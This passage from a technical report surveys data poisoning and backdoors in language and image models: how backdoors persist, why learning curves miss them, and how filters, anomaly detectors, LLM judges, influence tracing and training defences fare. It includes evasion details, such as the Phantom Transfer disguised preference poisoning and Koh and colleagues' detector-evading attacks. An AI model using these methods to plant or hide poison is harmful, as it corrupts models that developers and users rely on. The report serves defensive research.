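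Experiments on image classifiers suggest that a backdoor can survive even when it has almost no effect on the output. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), an edit to the network cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. A single training step then brought it back to between 76% and 100%, while a clean model stayed at 1–2% after the same step. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that training against a known trigger reduced that trigger's success to near chance, but other triggers still worked well. Both studies tested methods designed to remove backdoors, so ordinary clean training is unlikely to remove more.

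A developer rehearsing an attack can run the same relearning test on a language model. If the model needs far fewer poisoned examples than its matched clean run to reach a given success rate, some of the backdoor remains.

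## What does a learning-curve measure miss?

Learning curves show only harm that appears on the chosen test data, and a backdoor usually causes none there. A poisoned model may therefore not be resilient even if its learning curve stays close to that of its matched clean run. Developers of the largest models also rarely have a clean run to compare with.

### A backdoor barely moves the clean curve

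For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If general damage follows the simplest version of the power law from Halder and colleagues, with the exponent and the constant both equal to 1, then Δ equals this poison rate, and perplexity on clean text rises by 0.00016%.

No realistic experiment could detect the poison's expected effect on loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.00267 in loss between seeds, for a model with about 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens. That is about 0.27% in perplexity, or some 1,700 times the poison's expected effect. If the 13-billion-parameter model were equally noisy, it would take about 22 million poisoned runs and as many clean ones for the gap between them to reach two standard errors.

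Benchmark scores also vary with the training seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks. The paper tested an unusual kind of early training, and its measured effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. A single pair of runs could therefore have shown an effect in the wrong direction.

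The 0.00016% figure is rough because Halder and colleagues fitted the law at far higher poison rates, and it may not hold at such low ones. But a different exponent probably wouldn't make the backdoor visible. With an exponent of 0.5 and the same constant, perplexity would rise by about 0.13%, or half a standard deviation.

Δ can also rank models in the wrong order. The backdoor worked at least as well in the largest model as in the smallest, but Δ alone would rank the largest as the most resilient. The 250 documents were a smaller share of the largest model's training data, so a linear law predicts 22 times less damage to clean text in that model than in the smallest.

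The obvious remedy is to plot attack success beside the clean curve. Halder and colleagues could have plotted something similar, since they tested every poisoned model on both poisoned and clean text, but their scaling plots use only the clean results. Both kinds of test require knowing the trigger, so they work only in trial attacks, where researchers plant the poison themselves. Even a trial can mislead if it leaves out clean data that resembles the poison, because such data can make a backdoor stronger.

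### Damage that ordinary test data does not show

An attacker can also leave a model accurate on ordinary inputs but prone to errors when those inputs change slightly. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes such an attack. It alters each training image slightly, in some tests by no more than 3/255 of the brightness range per pixel. To find these alterations, the attacker alternates between training a model on both the original and altered images and adjusting the alterations so that the model's loss on each image stays low but curves sharply around that image.

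The curvature here describes how the loss responds to changes in the input, not in the model's parameters. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.1 on an image, but their curvatures in one feature, such as the brightness of a region, are 1 and 100. An ordinary validation test can't distinguish them. If that feature shifts by 0.2, the loss rises by half the curvature times the square of the shift, to 0.12 in the first model and 2.1 in the second.

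He and colleagues tested the attack only on the image classifiers VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They computed the alterations using VGG16, but these also worked against the other three networks. The table gives some of the results. The figures in the last column were found with DeepFool, a standard method of searching for the smallest change that makes a classifier err. They give the size of that change as a percentage of the image's overall magnitude.

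| Images | Network | Accuracy, clean and poisoned | Smallest harmful change, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | ResNet18 | 72%, 72% | 0.28%, 0.09% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | ResNet18 | 81%, 76% | 1.24%, 0.39% |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 89%, 75% | 1.19%, 0.32% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | VGG16 | 95%, 88% | 5.39%, 1.10% |

He et al. describe the clean and poisoned models as almost equally accurate. That is true for TinyImageNet, where no network lost more than one percentage point. On the other two datasets, the networks lost between 4 and 14 points, which a matched clean run would have revealed. Someone who has only the poisoned model is less likely to notice the attack, because an accuracy of 75% may not seem odd on its own.

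Random noise is enough to expose the weakness, without a deliberate attack on the finished model. It lowered the clean VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 89% to 80%, and the poisoned one's from 75% to 45%.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The attacker in these experiments has access to the whole training set, whereas someone who posts text on the web can affect only a tiny part of a corpus. Text also has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, though typing errors, rewording and changes of format probably come closest. But harm to a language model can appear late in another way, as when fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues more active.

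An experimenter can respond by plotting a second curve for slightly disturbed inputs, then plotting both curves again after post-training. This can work, since in the noise test accuracy fell by 9 points in the clean VGG16 and by 30 in the poisoned one. However, it reveals only weaknesses to the disturbances that the experimenter tests.

### Developers who can train only once

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats questions about training as questions of cause and effect. In those terms, the effect of poison is the average outcome of a training recipe with the poison minus the average outcome of the same recipe without it. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once sees one of those outcomes and has to estimate the other.

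Researchers usually train small proxy models instead of the full-size model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data mostly affect predictions in a similar way in models up to 175 times smaller than the one of interest, but that models 370 times smaller were poor proxies. Training settings also affect how well small models match large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that the correlation between small and large models' rankings of data recipes rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92 when the small models were trained with smaller step sizes than the standard ones.

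Backdoors, which neither result covers, pose an extra problem for small proxy models. If a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and a developer trains a small model on a random 1% of it, the sample will contain only two or three of them. That is far too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, so the small model will show no sign of it, even though a model trained on the full corpus would. The developer therefore has to keep the number of poisoned documents the same in both runs when studying this kind of backdoor, and the share the same when studying general damage.

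A small model may also be unable to perform the planted behaviour. König and colleagues point out that proxy models too small to have an ability cannot be used to study it. They are also wary of using fine-tuning as a low-compute substitute for pretraining. In privacy research, fine-tuning for several passes makes models look more prone to leaking their training data than a single pass of pretraining would. Poisoning studies that repeat the same examples many times may exaggerate vulnerability for the same reason.

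A predicted loss can also substitute for the clean run. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two formulas to models of up to 983 million parameters, then used them to predict the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The standard formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data, had a typical error of 0.0174. A formula that lets the two interact had an error of 0.0056, or about 0.6% in perplexity. Under the linear law, poison would have to make up about 0.6% of all tokens before its effect matched even the smaller error. The predicted model was also less than twice the size of the largest fitted model. König and colleagues report that several studies found such formulas to hold only while the mixture of training data stays the same.

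A developer can also compare the shape of a model's learning curve with the shapes of smaller models' curves. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) subtracted from each curve the loss that no amount of training would remove, then divided the result by its value at the end of the run. The curves for different model sizes then nearly coincided. When the step size fell to zero by the end of training, they differed for much of the run by less than the variation between random seeds. The language-model-style networks in these experiments had only about 10 to 80 million parameters and predicted chess moves or the contents of small images.

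Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in real language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and used it to monitor training. In one run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the ordinary loss curve showed a sudden rise only after 90% of training. A comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to go wrong at about 60%. The cause was a numerical bug that appeared only with certain batch settings, and the trouble began when the job restarted on different computing resources.

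This method is much better at detecting a sudden fault than steady poisoning. Bergsma and colleagues divide each curve by its own final loss. If poison raised the loss by 1% throughout training, the final loss would also be 1% higher, and the rescaled curve would not change. During a run the final loss is unknown, so they choose the value that best aligns the curve between 25% and 50% of training with the reference curve. That would also hide much of any steady effect. The reference curve comes from smaller models, and if they had trained on the same corpus, they would be poisoned too.

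König and colleagues also discuss making comparisons within a single run. A developer could plant several harmless triggers in different numbers of documents and keep some similar strings out of the data as controls. This would show roughly how attack success varies with dose, without a second model. The main difficulty is that one planted trigger may affect the others, which König and colleagues call interference. In the PoisonBench experiments, backdoors spread to triggers that were absent from the training data. Developers may also be reluctant to plant even harmless backdoors in a model they intend to sell.

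### Other reasons for a bent curve

The bug that Bergsma and colleagues found changed the learning curve's shape without any attack, and routine training choices can do the same. They found that step size, weight decay and batch size all affect the shape through a single quantity, roughly how far back in training updates still affect the current parameters. Changing any of the three gave matching curves if that quantity changed by the same amount. Since the shape can't be used to tell which of these settings changed, it is unlikely to identify poisoning as the cause.

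A change in the learning curve's shape doesn't always mean a worse model. Qiu and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a regression task without adjusting the step size to the width. The rescaled curves no longer coincided, even for small networks that reached almost the same final loss as with the adjustment.

Ajroldi and colleagues found that the loss falls more when the steps shrink at the end of training if the run uses larger step sizes, smaller batches, longer training or a bigger model. The gap in loss between two runs that differ in these settings can therefore widen or narrow near the end for reasons unrelated to their data.

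Data order also affects the final loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the data order produced nearly as much variation in that loss as changing both kinds of seed. Lower-quality text raises the loss too, and a learning curve cannot show whether somebody added that text on purpose.

These problems affect the monitoring of a live run much more than a controlled experiment. If a clean and a poisoned run differ only in the poison, and repeated runs show the same gap, the poison caused the gap. To investigate a live run, a developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the deviation and train from there twice, once with the suspicious documents and once without them. A third run could replace them with the same amount of ordinary junk text. If the junk changes the curve by the same amount, the cause is probably poor quality in general rather than anything specific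 to those documents.

Bergsma and colleagues diagnosed their bug in much this way, by varying the batch size and watching for the deviation. They also saw a false alarm late in training, when some larger models' curves fell below the reference because the models had improved disproportionately on their training text. Loss on held-out text still matched the projections, so held-out curves are safer to monitor.

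### What a resilience report should contain

Readers can judge a claim of resilience only if they know what the model was resilient to and how thoroughly researchers tested it. The table lists six things to report and how two of the main pretraining studies handled them.

| What to report | Souly and colleagues, gibberish backdoor | Halder and colleagues, general damage |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, as a count and a share of tokens | 100, 250 or 500 documents, with their average length | Share of tokens |
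| Clean curve against a matched clean run | No; compared the same model's output with and without the trigger | Yes, every 500 steps |
| Attack curve | Yes | No; plotted only results on clean text |
| Seeds | Three per setting | No repeats described |
| Training stage | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Attack type, with trigger and planted behaviour | Trigger followed by gibberish | Trigger followed by gibberish or French |

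The gaps partly reflect the studies' different aims, but they limit what a reader can conclude. A model that seems resilient in either study might not be resilient after post-training. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

A dose should also include the number of different poisoned documents. Halder and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of 100,000 sequences, so at high poison rates the same sequences may have appeared many times. Repeated nonsense might harm a model less than new nonsense once the model has memorised it, but they did not test this.

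Repeated runs take more compute than anything else on the list. When there isn't enough compute for them, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from how much the scores vary over the last few checkpoints of one run. This is much better than having no estimate, but those checkpoints share the same starting parameters and data order, so their scores may vary less than those of separate runs.

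Researchers who find no distortion should report the smallest distortion they could have detected. With three clean and three poisoned runs, and the seed noise that Ajroldi and colleagues measured, a rise in perplexity of less than about 0.4% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Under the linear law, a 0.4% rise corresponds to a poison rate of about 0.4%, which is more than 2,000 times the rate used to plant a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model.

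## Can poisoned data be found before training?

A developer who can't recognise poison from a learning curve can look for it in the data. Developers already filter web text heavily to remove junk, and the same filters remove some crude poison. They miss much more of the poison that resembles ordinary text, and an attacker who knows which filter a developer uses can write poison to get past it.

### How good does a filter need to be?

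Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean ones. The filter removes about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, and leaves two or three poisoned documents. Only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned, because clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by 400,000 to one.

This is an excellent result for protecting the model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents never planted the gibberish backdoor, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have been enough. Losing 100,000 clean documents hardly matters, since developers discard far more for other reasons. When *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reproduced the filters behind RefinedWeb, a well-known web corpus, they kept only 13% of the data.

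The false alarms are a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether an attack took place. Reading 100,000 documents at one a minute would take one person about ten months of full-time work. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged documents, would leave about 245 poisoned documents and 100 clean ones. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, but a harmless document odd enough to trigger one filter may well trigger another.

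An attacker can respond by adding more poison. Getting 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% takes 25,000 documents. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, the attacker would have to try to plant comments on about 19 million web pages. Writing a kind of poison that the filter doesn't catch takes much less effort, because 250 documents are then enough. A catch rate of 99% is therefore of little use without a description of the poison used in the test.

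### Records of where data came from

Official guidance puts provenance first, meaning the record of where data came from and who has changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises developers to log changes in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite. It also recommends digitally signing each version of a dataset and using cryptographic hashes, short codes that change whenever the file does. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC-NZ) and its international partners, treats training data as part of a supply chain, alongside software and hardware.

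Hashes stop the expired-domain attack and also reveal deletions, which no content filter can do because the deleted data is no longer there to flag. (According to Fendley and colleagues, researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion.) But a hash shows only that the data hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. If an attacker posts a comment before the crawler arrives, the hash is calculated from data that already includes the comment, so checking it won't expose the attack.

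The NSA also wants developers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data is "free from known compromised data". Because this covers only known compromises, a supplier could honestly certify data it had never checked for poison.

Provenance records are more useful once someone has identified a bad source, because the developer can then remove everything that came from it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested how well public information could identify such sources. They searched Common Crawl for output from Poison Fountain, a campaign that feeds bad code and text to AI companies' crawlers, and from tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Starting from web addresses disclosed on Reddit, they found 564 distinct documents in the crawls of early 2026. They found another 4,353 on two sites run by the developer of a tarpit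 called Iocaine. No post in their collection disclosed those two sites, so a blocklist based on the posts would have missed 88.5% of the documents they found.

### Deduplication and quality filters

Deduplication removes documents that are identical or nearly so, usually by comparing the short runs of words they contain. It works against attackers who reuse text. Zhang and colleagues found only 55 distinct documents among 179 pages captured from one blogger's home-made tarpit. Poison Fountain, however, generates new text for every request, and all 14 captures of its feed were different.

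Quality filters use either fixed rules or a classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that learns to distinguish a small set of high-quality text from ordinary web text and then scores every document. The developer keeps only the documents with the highest scores. A perplexity filter works similarly but uses a language model to find text that is unusually hard to predict.

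Such tests often catch undisguised poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a pretraining backdoor that used undisguised poison, and a ready-made quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. A perplexity filter would probably also catch Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents, which each contain hundreds of random tokens.

Poison Fountain's output is harder to filter because it reads like normal documentation and code. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from it in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found invented facts, misused programming functions or faulty logic in 68% of the responses they checked. They then rebuilt the filtering pipelines behind three public text corpora, and the table shows how much of each kind of text passed the filters.

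| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the pipelines kept a larger share of the poison than of ordinary web pages, partly because only 28.1% of those pages were in English. Genuine documentation is a fairer comparison, and no pipeline removed the poison at a clearly higher rate than it removed documentation. Most removals came from one rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. A perplexity filter would have favoured the poison, which had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for text from FineWeb.

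Filtering was even less effective against poisoned code. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, a model for writing code, kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The share of poisoned code containing defects was about two-thirds both before and after filtering. However, StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories, so the poisoned code would get in only if someone uploaded it to one, which an existing tool can automate.

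The tarpit results show how superficial the rules can be. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's page format and filled it with computer-generated nonsense. In the FineWeb pipeline, 91.9% of the pages survived when their paragraphs ended with full stops, compared with 16.4% when they did not. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents in the released FineWeb corpus and found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes, with phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". Nepenthes is meant to waste crawlers' time, but the page shows that deliberately generated nonsense can reach a corpus that developers use.

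Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this material, so the harm it would do is unknown. But they also tested the same filters on poison from three published attacks that are known to work. This poison passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean text it was based on.

Developers may also come to rely less on quality filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports experiments in which models trained on unfiltered data eventually did better than models trained on any filtered version of it. A developer with enough computing power would then have a reason to filter less, and would lose whatever protection the filters had happened to provide against poisoning.

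### Looking for outliers

The NSA's guidance also recommends anomaly detection before training, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. An anomaly detector represents each example as a point in a space with many dimensions and flags points that lie far from the rest. For text, the coordinates usually come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network calculates so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

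Attacks that evade such detectors predate current language models. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked simple classifiers protected by five detectors. One detector measured the distance from each point to its fifth-nearest neighbour. If an attacker places six poisoned points together, each has five close neighbours, so none looks unusual, however far the group is from everything else. Deduplication might catch the group if its points were nearly identical. Another detector measured each point's distance from the centre of its class. A few poisoned points barely move that centre, so the attacker can estimate how far from it a point can lie without being flagged, then search for the most damaging points within that limit.

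With 3% poison, these attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, designed without considering the detectors, failed against the same defences. Koh and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which an outsider would rarely have. They argue that defenders should plan for such an attacker anyway, because tests against naive attacks create a false sense of security.

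Rare poison can also evade many detectors for language models. These detectors group similar examples into clusters and look for a suspicious cluster, which a handful of poisoned examples may not form. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) tested clustering on 10,000 examples of translation data. As the poison rate fell from 5% to 1%, the share of clean examples wrongly flagged rose significantly. The rate is far lower, at 0.00025%, in the example of 250 poisoned documents among 100 million. Clustering also needs memory that grows faster than the dataset, and the researchers could not cluster their full translation dataset.

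Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid this by scoring each example separately. They calculate the gradient for the model's output layer, which is a large table of numbers, and break it down into independent directions of change. They then measure how evenly the gradient spreads over the sixteen strongest directions:

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

Each p is one direction's share of the total. The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole total and 1 if all sixteen contribute equally. Poisoned examples had higher scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to learn two things from a poisoned example, the ordinary task and the response to the trigger.

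The method caught every poisoned example in four sets of questions and answers, each with 10% poison. Judging from the published scores, it also discarded 8–10% of the clean examples in one dataset, but fewer than 0.1% in another. Every poisoned answer in these tests used the same words to invite the user to click on a malicious link, so a simple text search would have found them too. The method may therefore not catch every example of subtler poison.

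Scoring an example took 20 to 50 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 million documents would take one processor 23 to 58 days, or a few hundred processors several hours. Web pages are often longer than these questions and answers, so they could take longer to score. A large company could still manage the computation. But the method has not been tested on pretraining data, where a false-alarm rate of 8% would remove 8 million of those documents.

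Detectors did much worse in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), where the poison resembled ordinary contributions on the same subjects. The researchers set three anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, and also tried a language model as a judge. Most configurations found no poison. The best F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was 0.378. Since that detector flagged about as many examples as there were poisoned ones, it must have caught roughly 38% of them.

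*TraceGuard* (2026) looks instead for patterns that many examples share, because it assumes that poisoned examples must act together to influence a model. It suppressed a range of attacks on captioned images in 19 configurations, without being given the poison rate. The paper lists two remaining weaknesses, attackers who adapt to the method and false alarms on clean data. Detection may also have a theoretical limit. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of very wide networks, poison very close to clean data can remain effective while becoming invisible to one family of detectors.

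### Review by language models, and Phantom Transfer

A language model can judge each example by its meaning, which statistical filters can't do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a judge of this kind on a published set of backdoor examples containing the nonsense word "BadMagick", and it caught all of them. Subtle errors are harder for a judge to catch. When Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with human checkers was between 0.16 and 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the humans was 0.92.

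Draganov and colleagues then created poison with no visible defects. They told a model to answer everyday prompts briefly while favouring one target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), and removed every answer that seemed to refer to that target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. One example, from the set meant to promote the United Kingdom, correctly converts 15 °C to 59 °F.

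Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target. The researchers asked each model about 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion or country, and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini after various defences had processed the data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
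|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of examples at random (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Remove examples with unusual words, using a clean version for comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Group embeddings into clusters and remove suspicious ones | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Remove what an informed judge flags | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Remove what a classifier trained on the poison flags | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
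| Have another model reword every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The informed judge was a language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. An uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. The attackers had already used the same language model to remove suspicious answers, which helps explain why the judges flagged so few poisoned examples. They had adapted their poison to the filter, much as Koh and colleagues did. More importantly, removing the flagged examples barely weakened the attack, so the preference can't have come mainly from a few answers that revealed it.

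Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of even their strongest defences as marginal. That seems too pessimistic about rewording, which cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets. The rate rose for the fourth, the United Kingdom, but this could be chance, since a rate based on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Rewording still left a clear preference in every case. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin, but it had trained on examples of poison for the same four targets, an advantage no real defender would have.

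The attack also worked with a trigger. After training on 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, models favoured Catholicism more when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and neither filtering with the informed judge nor rewording the data removed this effect. Training models to favour Reagan when the prompt mentioned Catholicism worked much less well.

The attack had other weaknesses. GPT-4.1 could not produce effective poison in favour of Stalin, possibly because its safety training kept it from adopting the role. Success also varied unpredictably between models. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers after training but Catholicism in only 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%. Answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, passed on the preference much better than answers to factual questions. The rate for Catholicism exceeded 50% with 5,000 answers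 to the most open-ended prompts but stayed below 20% with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended ones.

The share of poison mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poison. The researchers' forum post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that a mixture of half open-ended poison and half clean data had no effect. If so, the two 40% mixtures may have matched because neither had much effect. But the contrast with undiluted poison is still good evidence that the share matters. Other attacks without a trigger show the same pattern.

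This dependence on the share of poisoned data limits who could carry out the attack. Someone who posts comments on web pages could not supply half of a developer's fine-tuning data, but a company that sells ready-made datasets could supply all of it. For the version without a trigger, mixing in plenty of data from other sources might therefore protect a model better than any of the filters in the table.

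Nobody knows what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording with particular people and places, and that different models learn similar enough associations for the poison to transfer. That could explain why open-ended answers work best, since they leave more room for such patterns. But when the researchers used a different method to make a model express the preference openly, the resulting data was less effective than the disguised poison, a result they found confusing.

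Judging examples one at a time can also miss poison whose effect depends on the surrounding clean data, such as the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

### Working backwards from harmful outputs

If a model has produced something harmful, a developer can try to trace that output to the training examples responsible and remove them before training the next model. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes far too much computing. Influence functions, the basis of the backdoor learning curve's slope, estimate the effect of removing each example without retraining.

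*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses the influence of training examples to find poison in the training data of a model that summarises documents. The method fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, then ranks the training examples by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents. A second check looks at the meaning of the highest-ranked examples. The method relies on each poisoned example having an unusually large effect, so it might miss poison like Phantom Transfer, whose effect seems to be spread over thousands of examples.

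Randomness in training is another difficulty, because an example may seem influential in one run and not in the next. *f-INE* (2025) tests statistically whether an example's influence stands out from this randomness. The paper applies the test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on slanted instructions about Joe Biden and abortion.

Tracing is less precise for pretraining data. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property being investigated. A high score also doesn't guarantee that removing the example will help. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing data or changing its weight. A developer would therefore still have to check by retraining without the suspect documents.

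Tracing also needs a harmful output to start from, and a backdoor may never produce one during testing.

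## Can training methods or tests of the finished model limit the damage?

Training methods and tests of the finished model can limit some of the damage, but most of the good results come from experiments in which the defender already knew something about the attack or the attacker didn't try to avoid the defence. The methods with mathematical guarantees require too much computation for large language models.

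### Poison that a model learns too fast

A developer who records the loss on each example during training may be able to spot poisoned examples because their loss falls unusually early. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) looked for this early drop in an image classifier trained on small photographs, 10% of them poisoned. In all nine backdoor attacks they tried, the average loss on poisoned images fell much faster than on clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two passes over the data.

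Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss doesn't work. Poisoned images have a low loss on average, but some have a high loss and would be missed, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. Later in training, many clean images also have a low loss and would be deleted.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the training procedure to widen the gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes, training lowers the loss on an image if it is above 0.5 and raises it if it is below. This keeps the loss on most clean images near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it still ends up lowest. The developer sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, training lowers the loss on the rest and raises it on the images set aside, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

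Across ten attacks, this method cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. When the data contained no poison, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on these photographs and by about 1.5 points on two other datasets. It was weakest against triggers that blend into the whole picture or combine ordinary features, and one attack that combined ordinary features still succeeded 29.8% of the time. None of the ten attacks used poison designed to escape this defence by being learned slowly.

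Published tests of the method on large language models are hard to find, and it would be difficult to use in pretraining. A model usually sees each web page only once, so developers can't compare its loss on a page between passes. The loss can fall only from one poisoned document to the next, and the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments appeared only after the model had read 100 or more of them. The loss on their poison would also never have been low. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the best possible loss on tokens drawn at random from it is about 10.8, far above that of ordinary text. The pages with the lowest loss would be licences, cookie notices and other text repeated across the web. The method suits fine-tuning better, because the datasets are small and developers often train on them several times.

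### Limits on what a model can absorb

Stopping training early can limit the damage even if the developer knows nothing about the attack. In the James Bond experiment, a model fine-tuned for two passes instead of ten mislabelled far fewer texts, and its accuracy on ordinary text was already high. The benefit shrinks as the amount of poison increases. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned the image network ResNet18 for 10 or 50 passes. With 5% poison, the shorter run lowered the attack's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.6%, but with 15% it lowered it only from 88.9% to 88.0%. In both cases, it also reduced accuracy on clean images by about 1.5 points. Regularisation, which worked well in their simpler classifiers, has a similar drawback. In pretraining, stopping early means giving up much of the capability the developer is paying for.

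Gradient clipping limits the size of each update. Most developers already clip the average gradient of a batch to keep training stable, but this shrinks the clean and poisoned parts together. Clipping each example separately does more:

g_clipped = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is the limit. If clean gradients have a length of about 1 and a surprising poisoned example has a gradient of length 20, a limit of 1 shrinks the poisoned gradient to a twentieth of its length. A backdoor can still build up through many small updates in the same direction, so clipping alone would probably slow an attack more than stop it. Clipping also requires a separate gradient for each example, which takes extra memory and time.

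Differentially private training, which was designed to protect privacy, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise. It guarantees that adding one example to the data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^b, apart from a small allowance for failure. (The privacy parameter b is usually written ε, but here ε is the poison rate.) For k examples, the limit is e^(kb). Suppose a clean training run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with an unwanted behaviour. With b = 1, ten poisoned documents can raise that chance to at most 2.2%. With 14 documents the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee anything against 250 documents, b would have to be below about 0.055, which requires a great deal of noise. Noise strong enough to mask the influence of ten poisoned documents also masks a true fact that appears in only ten, so the model would lose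 much of its rarer knowledge.

### Guarantees from partition and vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attacker can change a given answer by adding fewer than a certain number of examples, whatever those examples contain. In the best-known version, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021, the developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and uses their most common answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on its content, so adding an example affects only one model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists this method among the defences that work during training.

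With 101 models and a vote of 70 to 31, 19 poisoned examples can corrupt at most 19 models. If all 19 switch from the winning answer to the other one, the result is 51 to 50 and the answer stands. A twentieth could reverse it. In general, the answer is safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) / 2

added examples, rounded down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it may remove the example from one part and add it to another.

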